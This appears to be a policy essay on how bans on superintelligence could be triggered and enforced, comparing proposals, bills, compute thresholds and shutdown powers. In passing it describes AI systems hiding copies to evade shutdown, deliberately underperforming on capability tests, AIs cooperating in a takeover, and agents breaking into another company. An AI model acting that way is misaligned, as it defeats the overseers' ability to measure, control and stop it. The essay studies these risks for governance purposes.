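Several uneven AIs could also make up for each other's gaps. Savant and Planner would each have most of what the other lacks, and connecting two AIs is easier than teaching one of them everything. But they would have to trust each other. If the best system in each field remains a specialist, a takeover might require half a dozen AIs from rival companies to cooperate, and any one of them could warn the humans instead.

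## Whether a ban could be enforced after the first superintelligence exists

A government that learns of a dangerous AI in time still needs the legal power to stop it. Several proposals would create such powers or ban superintelligence outright. Some would limit how developers train AI, so they would apply before a dangerous system exists. Others would apply only once a system meets a definition of superintelligence or is about to do serious harm.

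### Where each proposal puts its trigger

The best-known proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. As published in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, it calls for a ban on "the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. An introductory paragraph, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would start before such a system exists, but the statement does not explain how anyone would know which project was going to produce one.

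The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, avoids this problem in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would limit computing power. Inspectors can work out how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, without knowing how intelligent the result will be. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide limit.

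Aguirre's Keep the Future Human divides AI into tiers. The tier just below full AGI is "expert-competitive" AI, which does most tasks as well as a human expert but has limited autonomy. Aguirre wants developers to stop before full AGI, which is one tier below superintelligence.

The strictest bill in the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders' office, it would cover systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", systems that could easily be modified to do so, and any AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Developers would have to pause advanced AI work until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The agency would also supervise the destruction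 of any superintelligence that somebody built anyway.

Other bills rely on tests or signs of danger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would let the government block dangerous models: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. A fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency shutdowns (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). None of these bills is law.

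| Proposal | What triggers it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | A project to develop superintelligence | Before, if anyone can identify the project |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Computing power | Before |
| Aguirre's tiers | Full AGI | Before |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI work, then a system that meets the definition | Before, at and after |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards, or an emergency | Before a company uses the model, or after |
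| MONITOR Act | The release of an advanced model | Before release, but perhaps after the system exists |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A risk of catastrophic harm | After |

The MONITOR Act's timing matters because the first superintelligence would probably spend some time inside its developer's data center before anyone applied to release it. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before the developers themselves used them.

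### If the first system is decisive

A ban triggered by the existence of Titan, the imagined system far ahead of humans in every field, would come too late. Once Titan had access to the outside world, no agency could have it destroyed against its will. The ban could work only if the developer had kept Titan disconnected, realized at once what it had built, and agreed to give it up.

The threat of punishment might still stop people from building Titan. Under the Sanders bill, offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". These penalties would discourage developers who knew a project was likely to exceed the legal limit. They would have less effect on developers who expected to stay just below it, and hardly any on those who expected Titan to obey them, since the owner of an obedient Titan would have little to fear from prosecutors.

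Even a ban on *developing* superintelligence might not stop developers before they build one, because they can't tell from the plan for a training run exactly what the model will be able to do. If they discover that it is superintelligent by testing the finished model, they have already broken the law.

### If the first system is modest

There would be a period when people could still shut down Generalist, the imagined system slightly better than the best person at everything, but they would first have to recognize what it was. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July 2026. Two weeks is a small part of a period that lasts years, but it is plenty of time for a system to copy itself. A well-behaved Generalist could be harder to notice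 than those agents, which had broken into another company, because the only unusual thing about it might be the quality of its work.

The government would also need the power to act on what it knew, and it already has some. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. The bills would add more powers, some of them only for emergencies. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but its emergency authority covers only models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let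 Washington block?* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

Generalist might not count as an emergency while it was still weak enough to stop. If it planned to take power in five years, nobody could show at first that the danger was imminent, and by the time somebody could, it might have had five years to improve. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that emergency powers are of little use unless officials know what evidence triggers them and have tested the shutdown procedure.

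A shutdown order also has to reach every copy. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to turn their models off, which would deal with the copies on their own computers. Suppose the system has hidden other copies elsewhere, and investigators have a 95 percent chance of finding each one. Their chance of finding every copy would be about 60 percent if there were ten, but less than 1 percent if there were a hundred. If the developer had let people download the model, investigators would have little chance of finding every copy.

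The owner of the first superintelligence might not cooperate either. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that ignored an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, which the owner might consider a reasonable price for keeping the system. Owners can also try to weaken the law in advance. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

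If the owner is in another country, no domestic law will be enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter each other through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Any state that tried to build a superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, missiles. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that this deterrence works only if every major state believes its rivals take superintelligence seriously and will act, and that their attack will either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it bet, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it. The threshold for superintelligence is also much vaguer than for a bomb, and sabotage might delay a project by only a few months.

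Doubts about whether a ban could be enforced are greatest if the first superintelligence is only modestly superior to humans. Few governments would risk a war over a machine that is slightly better than the best scientists, even if it might be far better within a year or two.

After one successful shutdown, the government would still have to stop other projects. If the cost of a given amount of AI work keeps falling by about 75 percent a year, a system that cost $1 billion to build would cost a little over $60 million two years later. The number of projects to find and stop would keep growing, so the government would probably need an earlier trigger anyway.

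### If the first system is uneven

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the day Sanders announced his bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Astra solved almost all the hard mathematics and physics problems researchers gave it, but the best models of late 2026 still did poorly at designing new AI tests and running small businesses. The proposals differ on whether such a system counts as a superintelligence.

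| Definition | Would Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Sanders bill: matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks | Arguably yes |
| Sanders bill: could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Almost certainly not |
| Statement on Superintelligence: outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks | No |
| Aguirre's expert-competitive AI: most tasks at expert level, limited autonomy | Perhaps |
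| Aguirre's superintelligence: far above humans "across all domains" | No |

OpenAI may have released a superintelligence under the first definition on the day Sanders proposed to ban it, but it was not close to doing so under the last. A court would have to decide whether "human" performance means that of an average person or an expert, and whether mathematics, physics and programming are a broad enough range. The required level of ability also matters. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as covering systems that exceed human ability, while the sponsors' summary also includes those that only match it.

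A more exact test wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose a regulator defines "essentially all" as at least 90 percent of a list of 100 tasks. A system that beats every human at all 60 technical tasks on the list but at only 10 of the other 40 scores 70 percent and is legal. If the regulator divides each technical task into five smaller ones, the same system scores 310 out of 340, or 91 percent, and is illegal.

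A developer could also stay within the law by leaving a few weaknesses unfixed. The Sanders bill partly prevents this by covering systems that someone could easily modify to qualify, though "easily" is also hard to define. An AI that understood the test might do badly on purpose.

Even much simpler terms can take years to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, the "critical" incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

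### Acting earlier, and what it costs

A trigger based on computing power works the same way whether the first superintelligence would be decisively, modestly or unevenly superior to humans. It also lets a government act while a project has only its chips. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but would require only reports at that level. MIRI's treaty would use such thresholds to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

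Better algorithms get the same result from less computing power. If they become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now will take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, or less than 5 × 10^23 if they become six times as efficient each year. A fixed limit on computing power would then let through models far more capable than those it was meant to stop. Limits in dollars go out of date even faster, because hardware gets cheaper too. The Kill Switch Act would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, but if costs fell 75 percent a year, the same system would take under $2 million worth after three years.

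MIRI's draft treaty calls its own numbers "guesses" that need more study. A regulator could lower the limit every year, but each cut would extend the restrictions to smaller companies and eventually universities. The regulator could also restrict research into better algorithms, but that research is much harder to inspect than a data center.

Specific abilities don't go out of date in this way. The most important ability to watch is automated AI research, because it could produce the others. Under the SAFE AI Act, federal evaluators could make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the evaluators ban fully automated AI research. A weaker bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have the government track such research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents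 it as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, who wanted the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development.

A ban triggered by specific abilities suits an uneven system because nobody has to decide whether the system is superintelligent overall. But tests can miss an ability, and testing usually happens after training, when the model already exists. The abilities that trigger the ban also have good uses, since an AI that can find security holes can help close them.

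Every early trigger also means giving up benefits from systems that might have been harmless. Astra already does physics calculations cheaply, and a more capable successor might find drugs or materials that people would otherwise not have for decades. How much benefit is worth giving up depends on which kind of superintelligence comes first. If it is Titan, and Titan would be dangerous, even a long delay is worthwhile. If it is Generalist and stays that way for thirty years, an early ban would sacrifice large benefits and mostly prevent harm that people could have dealt with as it arose.

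Early limits also have to apply abroad. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI argues that superintelligence threatens everyone wherever it is built, so restraining American developers isn't enough. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said they would support slowing down if other countries did too.

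### Whether a weak superintelligence would change minds

Perhaps no government will accept the drawbacks of a ban until it has seen a superintelligence. If so, a weak superintelligence that frightened people without doing irreparable harm might be the best chance of getting strict laws.

The events of 2026 give this argument some support. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote a letter citing the summer's incidents as a reason for binding safety standards. By December, Congress had three serious bills before it, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call that a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

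But Congress hadn't passed any of them, and Cappelletti thinks the Sanders bill is unlikely to pass. Lack of public concern doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In the polling Mowshowitz cites, 64 percent already agreed with the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025, and only 5 percent supported the status quo. A weak superintelligence might also make a ban less popular. If it behaved well and cured diseases, it would gain millions of users and very rich owners, all of whom would object to switching it off. If its developer kept it secret, it wouldn't change anyone's mind.

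If Congress took a weak superintelligence as a warning and passed the SAFE AI Act the next day, most of the act's rules might first apply to a much stronger system. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's current rate, time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, from 27 hours to more than 860, or about five months of full-time work.
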